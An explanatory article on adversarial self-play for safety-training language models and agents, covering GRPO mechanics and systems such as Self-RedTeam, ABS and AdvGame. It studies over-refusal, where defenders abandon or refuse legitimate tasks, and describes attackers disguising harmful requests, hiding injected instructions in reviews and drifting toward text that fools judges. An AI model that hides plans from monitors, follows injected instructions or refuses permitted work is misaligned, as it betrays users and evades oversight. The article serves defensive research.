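# Adversarial self-play for training safer AI agents, and whether the robustness transfers to new environments

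## AI agents, prompt injection and group-relative policy optimisation

Adversarial self-play trains two AI models, an attacker and a defender, against each other. The attacker is a language model that writes inputs meant to make the defender behave unsafely. The defender is the model that developers want to make safe. As one improves, the other gets harder practice. Programs learned backgammon and Go by playing against themselves long before researchers tried self-play on language models. Researchers applied it to the safety of chat models from about 2024, and in 2025 and 2026 extended it to AI agents, which read web pages, emails and files that strangers can write or edit.

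A defender needs to do more than resist the attacker it trained against. Developers need its robustness to transfer, which means persisting under conditions the defender did not meet in training. Whether self-play achieves this depends a good deal on what the attacker can write and on how the training rule updates the two models after wins and losses.

### How an injection hijacks an agent

An agent is a language model that can use tools, which are functions such as searching the web, opening a file, sending an email or making a payment. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, usually the function's name and arguments. Ordinary software then runs the function and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next words. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

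An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in third-party content that an agent reads while working for its user. For example, suppose a user asks an agent to compare two hotels, and one of the guest reviews it reads tells any AI to urge the user to exercise every day. If the agent compares the hotels and then recommends a morning run, the attack has worked. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI used this exercise goal as one of the goals for training an attacker model in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024). With a different goal, such as forwarding the user's mail, the same kind of attack causes a data breach.

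The trick works because the user's request and the stranger's review reach the model in the same stream of text, and only the model's training separates an instruction to follow from a passage to report on. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, distinguishes threats that come from the user from threats that come through a tool's output, which can be malicious even when the user is honest.

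Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking a chat model, where the user is the adversary and wants text that the model should not produce for anyone. In an injection the user is the victim, and the injected request may be innocent. Advice to exercise, for example, would be a good answer if the user had asked for it. Beutel and colleagues point out that an injection can target any behaviour the user did not want, even a reply in another language.

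Prompt injections are harder to score than most jailbreaks. A classifier for harmful text can act as the judge (the model or program that decides whether an attack succeeded) for most jailbreaks, but no single classifier covers every possible injected goal. Beutel and colleagues had a language model write each goal together with its own yes-or-no question, such as whether the answer urges daily exercise, and used the judge's probability of "yes" as the attacker's reward. A chat model can refuse a jailbreak, but an agent that meets an injection should ignore it and finish the user's task, such as comparing hotels. An agent that drops the task avoids the hijacking but still fails its user. This is a form of over-refusal (refusing or abandoning legitimate requests), which can make a defender look safer than it is.

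### From red teaming to two-player games

Developers first looked for unsafe behaviour by paying people to write test inputs, which is slow and expensive. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to write the tests for another. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults.) A classifier then scored the replies of a chatbot with 280 billion parameters and flagged tens of thousands of replies as offensive. The methods for writing the tests ranged from plain prompting to reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for its actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well.

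The obvious way to repair known faults is static adversarial training, which trains the defender on attacks from a fixed dataset or from an attacker that does not learn. The Ant Group work is a recent example for agents. A DeepSeek model wrote 20,000 user prompts and 5,000 tool outputs, and the agent then practised in a sandbox that simulated the tools. It was rewarded for calling tools on harmless requests, refusing malicious ones and asking the user for confirmation in doubtful cases. Sha and colleagues report much better resistance on InjecAgent, a public set of injection tests, with little loss of general skill at using tools. However, their scoring counts any request for confirmation as a recognised threat, so an agent that asks too often scores higher on that test. The attacks in the dataset also do not adapt as the agent changes.

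Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, give two reasons why that last point matters. First, a fixed set of prompts can miss the situations in which a model most needs to improve, because whoever collected them did not know where the model would be weak. Second, once the model answers all the prompts well, the reward no longer separates better answers from worse ones, so the prompts stop helping it improve.

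Beutel and colleagues observe that an attacker trained with reinforcement learning tends to find one successful attack and repeat it almost word for word, because repeating it earns as much reward as inventing a new one. This narrowing is called mode collapse. To counter it, they showed the attacker its earlier attempts and rewarded it for succeeding in a new style. The target model stayed fixed throughout, so their method improved red teaming but was not yet self-play.

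Zheng and colleagues alternated between training the attacker for 400 steps and the defender for 200. The attacker's reward rose when the defender's answer was unsafe and when the prompt differed from earlier ones in wording and meaning. They trained the comparison model with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback on a fixed set of prompts. The table gives attack success rates (ASR), the percentage of attacks that achieve their goal.

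| Test prompts | Fixed prompts | Two-player game | Game with diversity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-teaming set | 10.9 | 9.3 | 4.5 |
| BeaverTails | 8.3 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| ToxicChat | 24.1 | 21.9 | 14.4 |
| Jailbreaks of less common types | 16.7 | 15.4 | 10.4 |

The game alone helped only a little. Most of the gain came with the diversity reward, which suggests that a learning opponent is useful mainly when it keeps finding different attacks. All four sets of test prompts were fixed, so the tests did not measure how the defender would fare against an attacker who studied it and adapted. The models were also chat models, with no tools and no task to complete.

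### Group-relative policy optimisation, step by step

Zheng and colleagues trained both players with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard method. Most of the later systems use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO to train a mathematics model at the Chinese company DeepSeek. A reward of 0.6 is good on a hard task and poor on an easy one, so both methods compare each reward with a baseline, the reward expected on that task. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the baseline, and this network is typically about as large as the model being trained. GRPO calculates the baseline from other attempts at the same task, which saves memory. This is useful in self-play, where attacker and defender might otherwise each need a value model.

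One round of GRPO goes like this:

1. The current model makes G attempts at the same task. Each complete attempt, from first input to final answer or action, is a rollout.
2. A judge, a reward model or a simple rule gives each rollout a reward, r₁ to r_G.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. This gives each rollout its advantage: how much better or worse it did than its group.
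5. It changes the model's weights so that the tokens (words or pieces of words) in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.

In symbols, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage, so an agent's decisive mistake and the harmless steps before it get equal blame.

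The update itself has two brakes. Let ρ be the probability that the updated model gives to a token, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it produced the rollout. For each token, GRPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL

and averages this over the tokens of each rollout and then over the group. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at the usual 0.2, a token in a good rollout earns nothing more once its probability has risen by a fifth, and a token in a bad one gets no further push once its probability has fallen by a fifth. This brake only bites when the trainer makes several updates from the same batch of rollouts, since ρ starts at exactly 1.

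The KL term also limits how much training changes the model. KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a frozen reference model, usually the one from which training started, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Shao and colleagues estimate the divergence for each token as x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability divided by the current model's. This estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. They used 64 rollouts per question and a β of 0.04.

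Suppose an attacker makes eight attempts to inject the same agent and succeeds once. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful attack gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the success is weighted seven times as heavily as each failure.

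### What has changed since 2024

Few projects now run GRPO exactly as DeepSeek published it. The most common change is to drop the KL term. Hugging Face's widely used open-source implementation sets β, the coefficient on that term, to zero by default, according to its *GRPO Trainer* documentation. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes current practice as using a small constant β or none.

Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the KL penalty exists to keep a model near the kind of text on which its learned reward model is accurate. A rule can check a mathematics answer without a reward model, so they see no need for the penalty there. The same reasoning applies to an agent if a program checks whether a forbidden email was sent. It applies much less well if another language model judges the outcome, because an attacker trained without the penalty can drift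 towards text that fools the judge.

Liu and colleagues also remove two divisions. Dividing by a rollout's length penalises a long failure less per token than a short one, which encourages longer failures. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always fails or almost always passes. They call the method without these divisions Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right".

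It is less clear that the second division, by the group's standard deviation, is a fault. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with rewards of 0 and 1 the strength of a GRPO update is exactly that standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G for k successes in G rollouts. Without the division, the strength is the square of that number. The division therefore raises the strength from 0.11 to 0.33 for one success in eight, and from 0.25 to 0.50 for an even split, which gives rare successes relatively more weight. In the paper's controlled simulation, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. An attacker facing a strong defender rarely succeeds, so it would presumably benefit from the division. However, the division would also strengthen updates from the occasional attack that the judge wrongly scored as a success.

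*DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. With ε at 0.2 in both directions, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it is clipped, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. This makes it hard for unlikely tokens to become common, so the sampled answers grow alike. The higher limit kept the answers more varied. *AgentMath* (2025) used the higher limit and also omitted the KL term when training a mathematics agent that uses tools. Another variant, group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), computes ρ once for a whole response rather than for each token, as Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* explains.

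### When every rollout gets the same score

If all eight attacks fail, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantages to zero in this case. The group's rewards then produce no update, and the computing time used for the eight rollouts is wasted. The same happens if all eight attacks succeed. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes this zero-variance problem in agents that call tools, whose rollouts take more computation than a chat reply because each one may involve many steps.

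If the attacker wins each rollout independently with probability p, all G rollouts in a group have the same outcome with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. The table gives this probability for a small and a large group.

| Attacker's chance of winning | Silent groups, 8 rollouts | Silent groups, 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | almost none |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 4% |
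| 1% or 99% | 92% | 53% |

Silent groups also occur outside extreme cases. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups would be silent at eight rollouts per problem on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 mathematics problems with measured success rates.

In self-play, neither player learns to attack or defend better from groups in which the same side always wins. Suppose the attacker's group consists of eight attacks on one task, and the defender's of eight attempts at a task under one attack. If the attacker always loses, it has no success to reinforce, and the defender has no failure to move away from. If the attacker always wins, the defender has no resistance to reinforce, and the rewards don't distinguish the attacker's good attacks from its weak ones. The defender's reward for completing its task may still vary within the group, which keeps the training curves moving, but those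 updates teach it the task without improving its security.

Larger groups help but take more compute. Bay and Yearick calculate that a task with a 50% success rate needs 11 rollouts to come within 5% of the update that an unlimited group would give, and a task with a 5% success rate needs 69. *DAPO* instead keeps sampling, discards groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, and fills the batch with mixed ones. Its developers had already raised their model's score on a mathematics competition from 30% to 42% with other changes, and adding this one raised it to 50%. Neither method helps in a match that the agent has no chance of winning. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) states that no way of choosing prompts can create a gradient, the direction for an update, where the chance of success is zero.

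It is harder to establish how much silent groups harm training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of problems on which every rollout failed and found that it correlated with worse performance (−0.86). But weaker models fail more problems anyway, so the correlation is little evidence of cause. Hugging Face's trainer logs this share by default, and in a self-play run, a rise in it would be among the first signs that one side had become much stronger than the other.

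### Two learners and a moving target

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. For example, an attacker can hide an instruction in either a hotel review or a calendar invitation, and a defender can carefully inspect only one of the two. The attacker wins if the defender inspects the wrong one. If the attacker favours reviews, the defender does best to inspect reviews, and the attacker then does best to switch to invitations. The only stable arrangement is for both to choose at random with equal odds, in which case the attacker wins half the time. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone.

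Two learners do not necessarily settle on an even split. Each may keep chasing the other's latest move, from reviews to invitations and back. Their choices average out to half and half over a long run, but at any given moment the defender leans heavily towards one of the two, and the developer has to ship a version from one such moment.

Zheng and colleagues prove that their game approaches a Nash equilibrium, with the remaining distance shrinking in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. The proof applies to the average of the strategies from all rounds and assumes that each player solves its problem perfectly in every round. Their algorithm keeps only the last checkpoint (saved copy of the model), so the theorem does not cover the model it produces. Of the later systems, Self-RedTeam adds a theorem about safety at the equilibrium, and ARLAS trains its agent against all earlier attackers (population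 training), which is closer to the average used in the proof.

Even a perfect equilibrium would cover only the attacks that this attacker can write, as scored by this judge. If the attacker writes only hotel reviews, the defender can reach equilibrium without having seen a poisoned invitation.

Self-play also changes the training data as the players learn, whereas a model trained on a fixed dataset sees the same distribution throughout. The defender's prompts in each round come from the previous round's attacker, so every update to the attacker alters the defender's data, and the reverse. The defender may lose a skill that recent attacks have not required. Training curves also become hard to interpret, because a falling attack success rate may mean that the defender has improved or that the attacker has collapsed into repeating one stale trick. GRPO helps with part of this because it computes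 a new baseline from each group, while a value model would keep predicting results against an earlier opponent. The KL term needs more thought, because Zheng and colleagues penalise drift from the previous round's model rather than the original one, which steadies each round but lets both players drift far over many rounds.

Another problem with training agents in a pure zero-sum game is that a defender that does nothing never loses. Designers therefore add a reward for finishing the user's task. The game is then no longer strictly zero-sum unless the attacker is also rewarded when the task fails, and the equilibrium theory applies only loosely.

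### Five kinds of transfer, and three benchmarks

"Robust to unseen attacks" can mean very different things, so it helps to distinguish five kinds of transfer, all of which the hotel agent can illustrate.

- New attack wordings: the review still asks for exercise advice, in a phrasing that did not occur in training. The less common jailbreaks in Zheng and colleagues' test come under this heading, though they stretch it.
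- New tasks: the agent now has to book a room or dispute a bill, and the injection sits among different material.
- New tools or environments: the agent trained on simulated reviews and now works in an email program or a real browser, where pages are longer and instructions can hide in other places.
- New adaptive attackers: somebody trains or tunes a fresh attacker against the finished defender, and keeps adjusting until something works. A defender that has merely learned its old opponent's habits should fail here.
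- Live deployment: the agent serves real users on real sites, where attackers choose their own goals and no judge marks the successful attacks.

Robustness in new environments does not guarantee robustness against new attackers. A defender trained on hotel tasks may stay robust on banking tasks but still fail against an attacker that has a day to study it.

AgentDojo and BrowserGym both recur in the evidence. AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs released in 2024, gives an agent simulated email, banking, travel and workplace-chat tools, and plants injections in what the tools return. Programs check separately whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the injected one, so an agent that gives up gets no credit for usefulness. BrowserGym, from the software company ServiceNow, gives agents a common interface for operating a web browser on tasks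 from several existing collections. Researchers who use it to study injections have to add the attacks themselves.

AgentHarm, a benchmark from the UK's AI Safety Institute and the security company Gray Swan AI, measures misuse. Its 110 base tasks are requests from the user for help with harms such as fraud or harassment, and a safe agent refuses them. These requests are closer to jailbreaks than to prompt injections, so an agent could refuse all of them and still obey the instructions injected in the hotel review.

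## Self-RedTeam: one model as both attacker and defender

Zheng and colleagues trained the attacker and the defender in turns. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, which trains both at once in a single model. A chat model writes an attack and then answers it, and the results for both roles update the same weights. Because the roles share weights, training needs no more memory than training the defender alone. Liu and colleagues also hoped that a model attacking itself would find its own weaknesses, whereas a defender facing an outside attacker might only learn to handle that attacker's usual methods.

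### A round of the game

Each round starts from a seed, a plain request taken from WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts for safety training. Half the seeds are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files. The other half look similar but are harmless, such as one for a program that reads public government files. Under the attacker's instructions, the model rewrites harmful seeds to make their purpose harder to notice, and harmless seeds to look suspicious while staying harmless. The same model then answers the new prompt under the defender's instructions. Half the seeds skip the rewriting and go straight to the defender, so that it also trains on plain requests.

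The judge is WildGuard, a seven-billion-parameter classifier that labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains a set number of points for a harmless answer and loses the same number for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for answering a harmful prompt or refusing a harmless one. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's total. If both amounts are one point, the main outcomes score as follows.

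| Prompt | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful and harmless | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Two more rewards are separate from this zero-sum game. Both roles get a small reward for following the required format, and the attacker is also rewarded if WildGuard puts its rewritten prompt in the same class as the seed. Without this faithfulness reward, the attacker could turn every harmless seed into a harmful prompt, and the defender would get less practice answering innocent requests that look suspicious.

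In both roles, the model must write out its reasoning before its prompt or answer. The opponent never sees this reasoning, and the judge doesn't score it. The attacker can therefore plan how to disguise a request without revealing the plan, and the defender can work out the real intent behind a prompt.

### The update

Self-RedTeam uses RE++ instead of GRPO. The two methods are related, and neither needs a value model. RE++ makes one attempt per prompt, rather than a group, and compares it with the rest of the batch. This takes less compute, and a seed on which the attacker always loses still produces an update. However, the baseline no longer reflects how hard each seed is, so an attack can score well just because its seed was easy.

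For role P (attacker or defender), the advantage of the token at position t is

A(P,t) = R(P) − β · (sum of the KL penalties from position t to the end)

The algorithm then subtracts the mean for that role and divides by the role's standard deviation. It feeds the result into the same clipped update as GRPO, with β set to 0.01.

Liu and colleagues found it particularly important to normalise rewards separately for the two roles. If the defender wins nine rounds in ten, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the pooled rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A successful attack would then get +1 and a failed one −1. Nine attacks in ten fail, so most of the attacker's updates would make its prompts less likely. With separate normalisation, a successful attack gets +3 and a failed one −0.33, so the attacker learns mainly from its rare successes. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three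 Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) includes a proof that the updates from the game cancel exactly in an extreme case, where a symmetric zero-sum game scores the same output once in each role and GRPO normalises the scores together. In Self-RedTeam the attack and the answer are different texts, so pooling would not cancel all the updates.

The game does not reward chat quality, and after self-play alone the main model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which measures it, fell from 19.2% to 10.5%. Its answers also shrank to a quarter of their former length. Liu and colleagues therefore made a second version that mixes in supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate 30,000 of its own earlier answers to ordinary prompts. This raised the win rate to 16.3%.

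### The safety theorem

Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the game, if the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely, including prompts the attacker never sends. In this version, an unsafe answer earns the defender −1, a safe answer earns 0 or more, and a refusal always counts as safe.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose the defender at equilibrium gave an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would score −1, the worst possible score. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender must already be scoring −1. But a defender that refused everything would score at least 0, so the defender could gain by switching to refusal, which cannot happen at an equilibrium.

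This argument assumes a fixed answer to each prompt, but language models usually sample their answers. With sampling, the argument shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least zero. A defender could meet that condition and still occasionally answer a prompt harmfully, if its good answers receive high enough rewards. *MAGIC* (2026) rules this out by restating the result for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to each prompt separately.

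The larger assumption is that training reaches an equilibrium. The theorem gives no reason to expect this, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the later version of their paper. They point out that the defender's rate of harmless answers settled near 100% during training, but that rate covers only the prompts it was trained on. The main model was not at the theorem's equilibrium, because after self-play with fine-tuning it still gave harmful answers 24% of the time on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts.

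"Safe" in the theorem also means safe according to the reward model. If WildGuard misclassifies a harmful answer as harmless, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it, so self-play doesn't reward finding that weakness. Natasha Jaques, a senior author of the paper, presented the work in a talk titled *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (Jaques, 2025). In the talk, she made the more modest claim that the game is "pointing us in the right direction" towards a provably safe model. That seems about right to me, because the theorem describes an end state without showing that training reaches it.

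### Self-play against one-sided training

Most of the experiments start from an "abliterated" Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters, whose tendency to refuse has been removed. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with attacker-only training against a defender that never changed, and with defender-only training on a fixed set of prompts.

The attacker-only model's attacks became repetitive. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics. The attacker-only model wrapped the request in a detailed story in 86% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used no single tactic in more than 30%. Self-play attacks were also more diverse in meaning than the attacker-only model's, by 21.8% in the 2025 version of *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* and by 17.8% in the ICML 2026 version.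 They were only about 4% more diverse than the untrained model's attacks, which suggests that self-play mostly prevented a loss of diversity.

The defender-only model soon gave almost no harmful answers to its training prompts, and it refused and complied correctly even more often than the self-play model. Yet it gave harmful answers to 69.5% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, largely because of its training data. The fixed set consisted of the plain seeds, without an attacker's rewriting, so the defender had learned to refuse open requests but had never practised on disguised ones. On plain harmful requests in another test, WildGuardTest, it failed only 3.4% of the time, close to the 2.0% for self-play. No defender trained on a fixed set of disguised prompts, so the experiment shows that practice on disguised prompts helps, but not whether the disguises must come from an attacker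 that keeps learning.

The paper's best-known result, a 65.5% improvement on WildJailbreak, compares the defender-only model's attack success rate of 69.5% with 24.0% for self-play plus fine-tuning. Part of that gain comes from the fine-tuning. Compared with defender-only training, self-play lowers the rate by 44% when both models are fine-tuned (from 43.2% to 24.0%) and by 23% when neither is (from 69.5% to 53.6%).

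The next table compares defender-only training with self-play, both with fine-tuning, on four starting models. The first three result columns show attack success rates, and the last shows the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model failed to answer. All figures are percentages.

| Starting model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless requests unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
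| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.5 → 53.9 | 19.3 → 17.8 | 32.8 → 33.0 | 1.5 → 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6 → 48.9 | 15.9 → 16.1 | 21.4 → 22.2 | 0.8 → 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 → 21.4 | 13.7 → 14.4 | 23.0 → 23.9 | 5.9 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 43.2 → 24.0 | 26.0 → 22.1 | 45.2 → 39.6 | 10.6 → 19.4 |

Self-play helped every model on WildJailbreak, the collection that also supplied the seeds. On HarmBench and DAN, two sets of jailbreaks from other sources, it made almost no difference except to the abliterated model, which also had the largest increase in over-refusal. Self-play without fine-tuning did better on HarmBench for all four models, so fine-tuning them to imitate ordinary answers may have undone some of the gain.

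Private reasoning reduced over-refusal in the Llama models. When Liu and colleagues removed the reasoning from self-play, the abliterated model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak dropped to 6.2%, but the model answered only 47% of the harmless requests, compared with 92% with reasoning. The Qwen models in the table answered about 90% or more with or without it. Because the comparison removes the reasoning altogether, it doesn't test whether hiding the reasoning from the opponent matters.

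Self-play without fine-tuning took 44% to 48% longer than defender-only training because the model also had to write the attacks. A run took a few hours on four GPUs.

### The objection to shared weights

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) raises two objections to Self-RedTeam. It first shows that the theorem's equilibria include a defender that refuses everything. This defender always scores 0, so if the attacker sends only prompts on which no answer can earn more than 0, neither player gains by changing strategy. An ideal defender, which refuses harmful requests and answers all others well, can also be at equilibrium, so reaching an equilibrium does not guarantee a useful model.

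This is a sound objection to the theorem, but it applies less to the training. La Malfa and colleagues leave the seeds out of their analysis, and half the seeds are harmless. As long as the attacker keeps them harmless, a defender that refuses everything loses reward on half its prompts. Liu and colleagues reply similarly in their later version, treating the extra rewards as approximate constraints, including one against refusing harmless requests. But that constraint also rules out the always-refusing defender their proof relies on. To repair the proof, they would have to assume that some permitted defender can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and answer both safely.

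The other objection concerns the shared weights. If r is the defender's reward, one round pushes the weights in the direction

r · (∇ log π(answer | attack) − ∇ log π(attack))

where π is the model's probability of producing the text and ∇ is the direction in which the weights must move to raise it. After a successful defence, the update makes the answer more likely and the attack less likely. After a successful attack, it does the reverse. Two separate models would receive the same pushes, each on its own weights. In a shared model, a change that improves one role can undo an improvement in the other. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model then settles into self-consistency, where its attacks no longer put real pressure on its defence.

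Liu and colleagues had already seen one sign of such leakage. With the standard Llama model, the attacker refused to write an attack in 25% of samples. The figure was about 0.1% or less with the Qwen models, so the leakage depends heavily on the starting model.

### Separate adapters for the two roles

La Malfa and colleagues propose a remedy in the same paper, so they tested Self-RedTeam against their own method. That method, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the original model and gives each role its own LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights. The adapters add 1% to 3% to the model's size. ABS keeps Self-RedTeam's prompts, judge and RE++ update. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) had already introduced AdvGame, a system that gives the two roles separate weights.

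The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Model | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original | 28.2 | 94.9 | 24.1 | 67.7 |
| 3B, Self-RedTeam | 23.4 | 88.5 | 15.6 | 60.3 |
| 3B, ABS | 12.2 | 72.1 | 8.8 | 32.0 |
| 7B, original | 27.9 | 89.7 | 23.4 | 61.3 |
| 7B, Self-RedTeam | 17.8 | 72.6 | 15.6 | 42.3 |
| 7B, ABS | 16.9 | 75.6 | 15.6 | 38.3 |
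| 14B, original | 14.6 | 84.5 | 11.9 | 64.7 |
| 14B, Self-RedTeam | 11.6 | 66.1 | 5.6 | 46.7 |
| 14B, ABS | 13.1 | 70.6 | 9.3 | 44.6 |

ABS is clearly better than Self-RedTeam at 3B, about level at 7B and mostly behind at 14B. At 3B, however, it may have beaten an unusually weak copy of Self-RedTeam. La Malfa and colleagues measured 88.5% on WildJailbreak for Self-RedTeam, while Liu and colleagues reported 51% to 54% for the same base model. The two teams' figures for the original model differ much less, at 94.9% and 86.6%. ABS was also less stable. One 7B run with larger adapters collapsed and ended up answering only 3% of harmless requests.

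La Malfa and colleagues tested the attackers separately, with 100 harmful requests and GPT-5.4 as the judge. Against the original model, the ABS attackers succeeded 35% of the time at 3B and 24% at 7B, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers. They then ran a cross-play tournament in which each method's attacker faced the other's defender. ABS attackers succeeded 17% of the time at 3B and 18% at 7B, while Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded 6% of the time at both sizes. The paper gives no tournament results for 14B.

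The tournament changes the attacker and the defender together, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap comes from each. The test against the original model is better evidence that ABS produces stronger attackers, although at 3B Self-RedTeam's attacker often wrote comments about improving a prompt instead of an attack. A stronger attacker did not reliably produce a safer defender. At 7B, the ABS attacker was more than twice as successful as Self-RedTeam's against the original model, but the two defenders performed about equally well on the fixed tests. ABS also freezes the original weights, while Self-RedTeam does not. A run with one adapter shared by both roles would have isolated the effect of separating the roles, but the comparison didn't include one.

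### The size of the conflict

In October 2026, several of the critics published a follow-up, *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), with Mickel Liu and Natasha Jaques from the Self-RedTeam team. They measured the conflict between the two roles directly in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. For each conversation, they calculated the update that each role would make to the shared weights and compared the directions using cosine similarity, where −1 means exactly opposed and 0 means unrelated. On harmful prompts, the average was −0.01, and 66% of conversations had a negative value, compared with 50% expected by chance. Combining the two updates cancelled about 0.9% of their squared length.

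The conflict is therefore real but very small in any one update. When the researchers ignored the rewards and just made each role's text more likely, the cosine became positive, at 0.06, so the opposing rewards cause the conflict. They took this measurement on the original model, before any shared-weight training, and small conflicts could still add up over hundreds of updates. But the measurement gives little support to the idea that the two roles largely cancel each other's progress.

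The follow-up also trains ABS adapters, using a variant of GRPO, against attackers that split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions over several turns. In one test, the attacker revised its approach after each of the defender's replies. La Malfa and colleagues changed only one player at a time, unlike in the earlier tournament. The trained defender reduced successful attacks from 18.6% to 8.2% against the original attacker, and from 23.5% to 10.9% against the trained one, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.1% to 7.4%. The test had no defender with shared weights, so it supports self-play with separate adapters but doesn't show that the adapters need to be separate.

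All these experiments use chat models without tools, and the attacker writes the user's messages. Self-RedTeam's rewards would need to change for prompt injection, because they favour refusing harmful prompts over finishing a task, and WildGuard would not flag a harmless injected goal such as the exercise advice.

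## AdvGame, MAGIC and AdvGRPO: separate attacker and defender models

Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play gives the attacker and the defender separate adapters on one frozen model. Three other systems for chat models use a separate model for each role: AdvGame (Meta, December 2025), MAGIC (Shanghai AI Laboratory, February 2026) and AdvGRPO (Microsoft, June 2026). This lets them pair a defender with a larger attacker, or with one that no longer tends to refuse. AdvGame's developers found GRPO unstable and replaced it, while the other two teams kept it and changed the training around it.

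### Why AdvGame is not a zero-sum game

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, by Anselm Paulus and colleagues, presents AdvGame, whose rounds resemble those of Self-RedTeam. The attacker rewrites a plain request from WildJailbreak, harmful or harmless, and the defender answers the new prompt. But AdvGame rewards the attacker on a different basis.

In a zero-sum game, the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, and it is easy to make a language model do badly. For example, a prompt that makes the defender produce gibberish would succeed, because gibberish neither helps with a harmless request nor handles a harmful one well. The attacker could then win by confusing the defender, which would get little practice at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. To avoid this, Paulus and colleagues give the attacker a narrower goal.

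| Original request | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflect it | Make the defender comply |
| Harmless | Comply | Make the defender deflect it |

The game is not zero-sum, because an answer can fail at both complying and deflecting. If the defender answers with gibberish, both players do badly. The attacker does well only by making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

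The objection applies less to Self-RedTeam than to a zero-sum version of AdvGame. WildGuard would probably label gibberish harmless and not a refusal. In Self-RedTeam's scoring, those labels would earn the defender full points on a harmless prompt, and on a harmful one they would only raise the attacker's score from −2 to 0. Paulus and colleagues did not train a zero-sum version of AdvGame, so the size of the problem in practice is unknown.

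To "deflect" a harmful request here means to engage with it and steer the answer towards safe information, rather than to refuse. The judge's instructions give 8 to 10 points for this and only 3 to 5 for a flat refusal, so a defender that refused everything would score poorly even on harmful requests.

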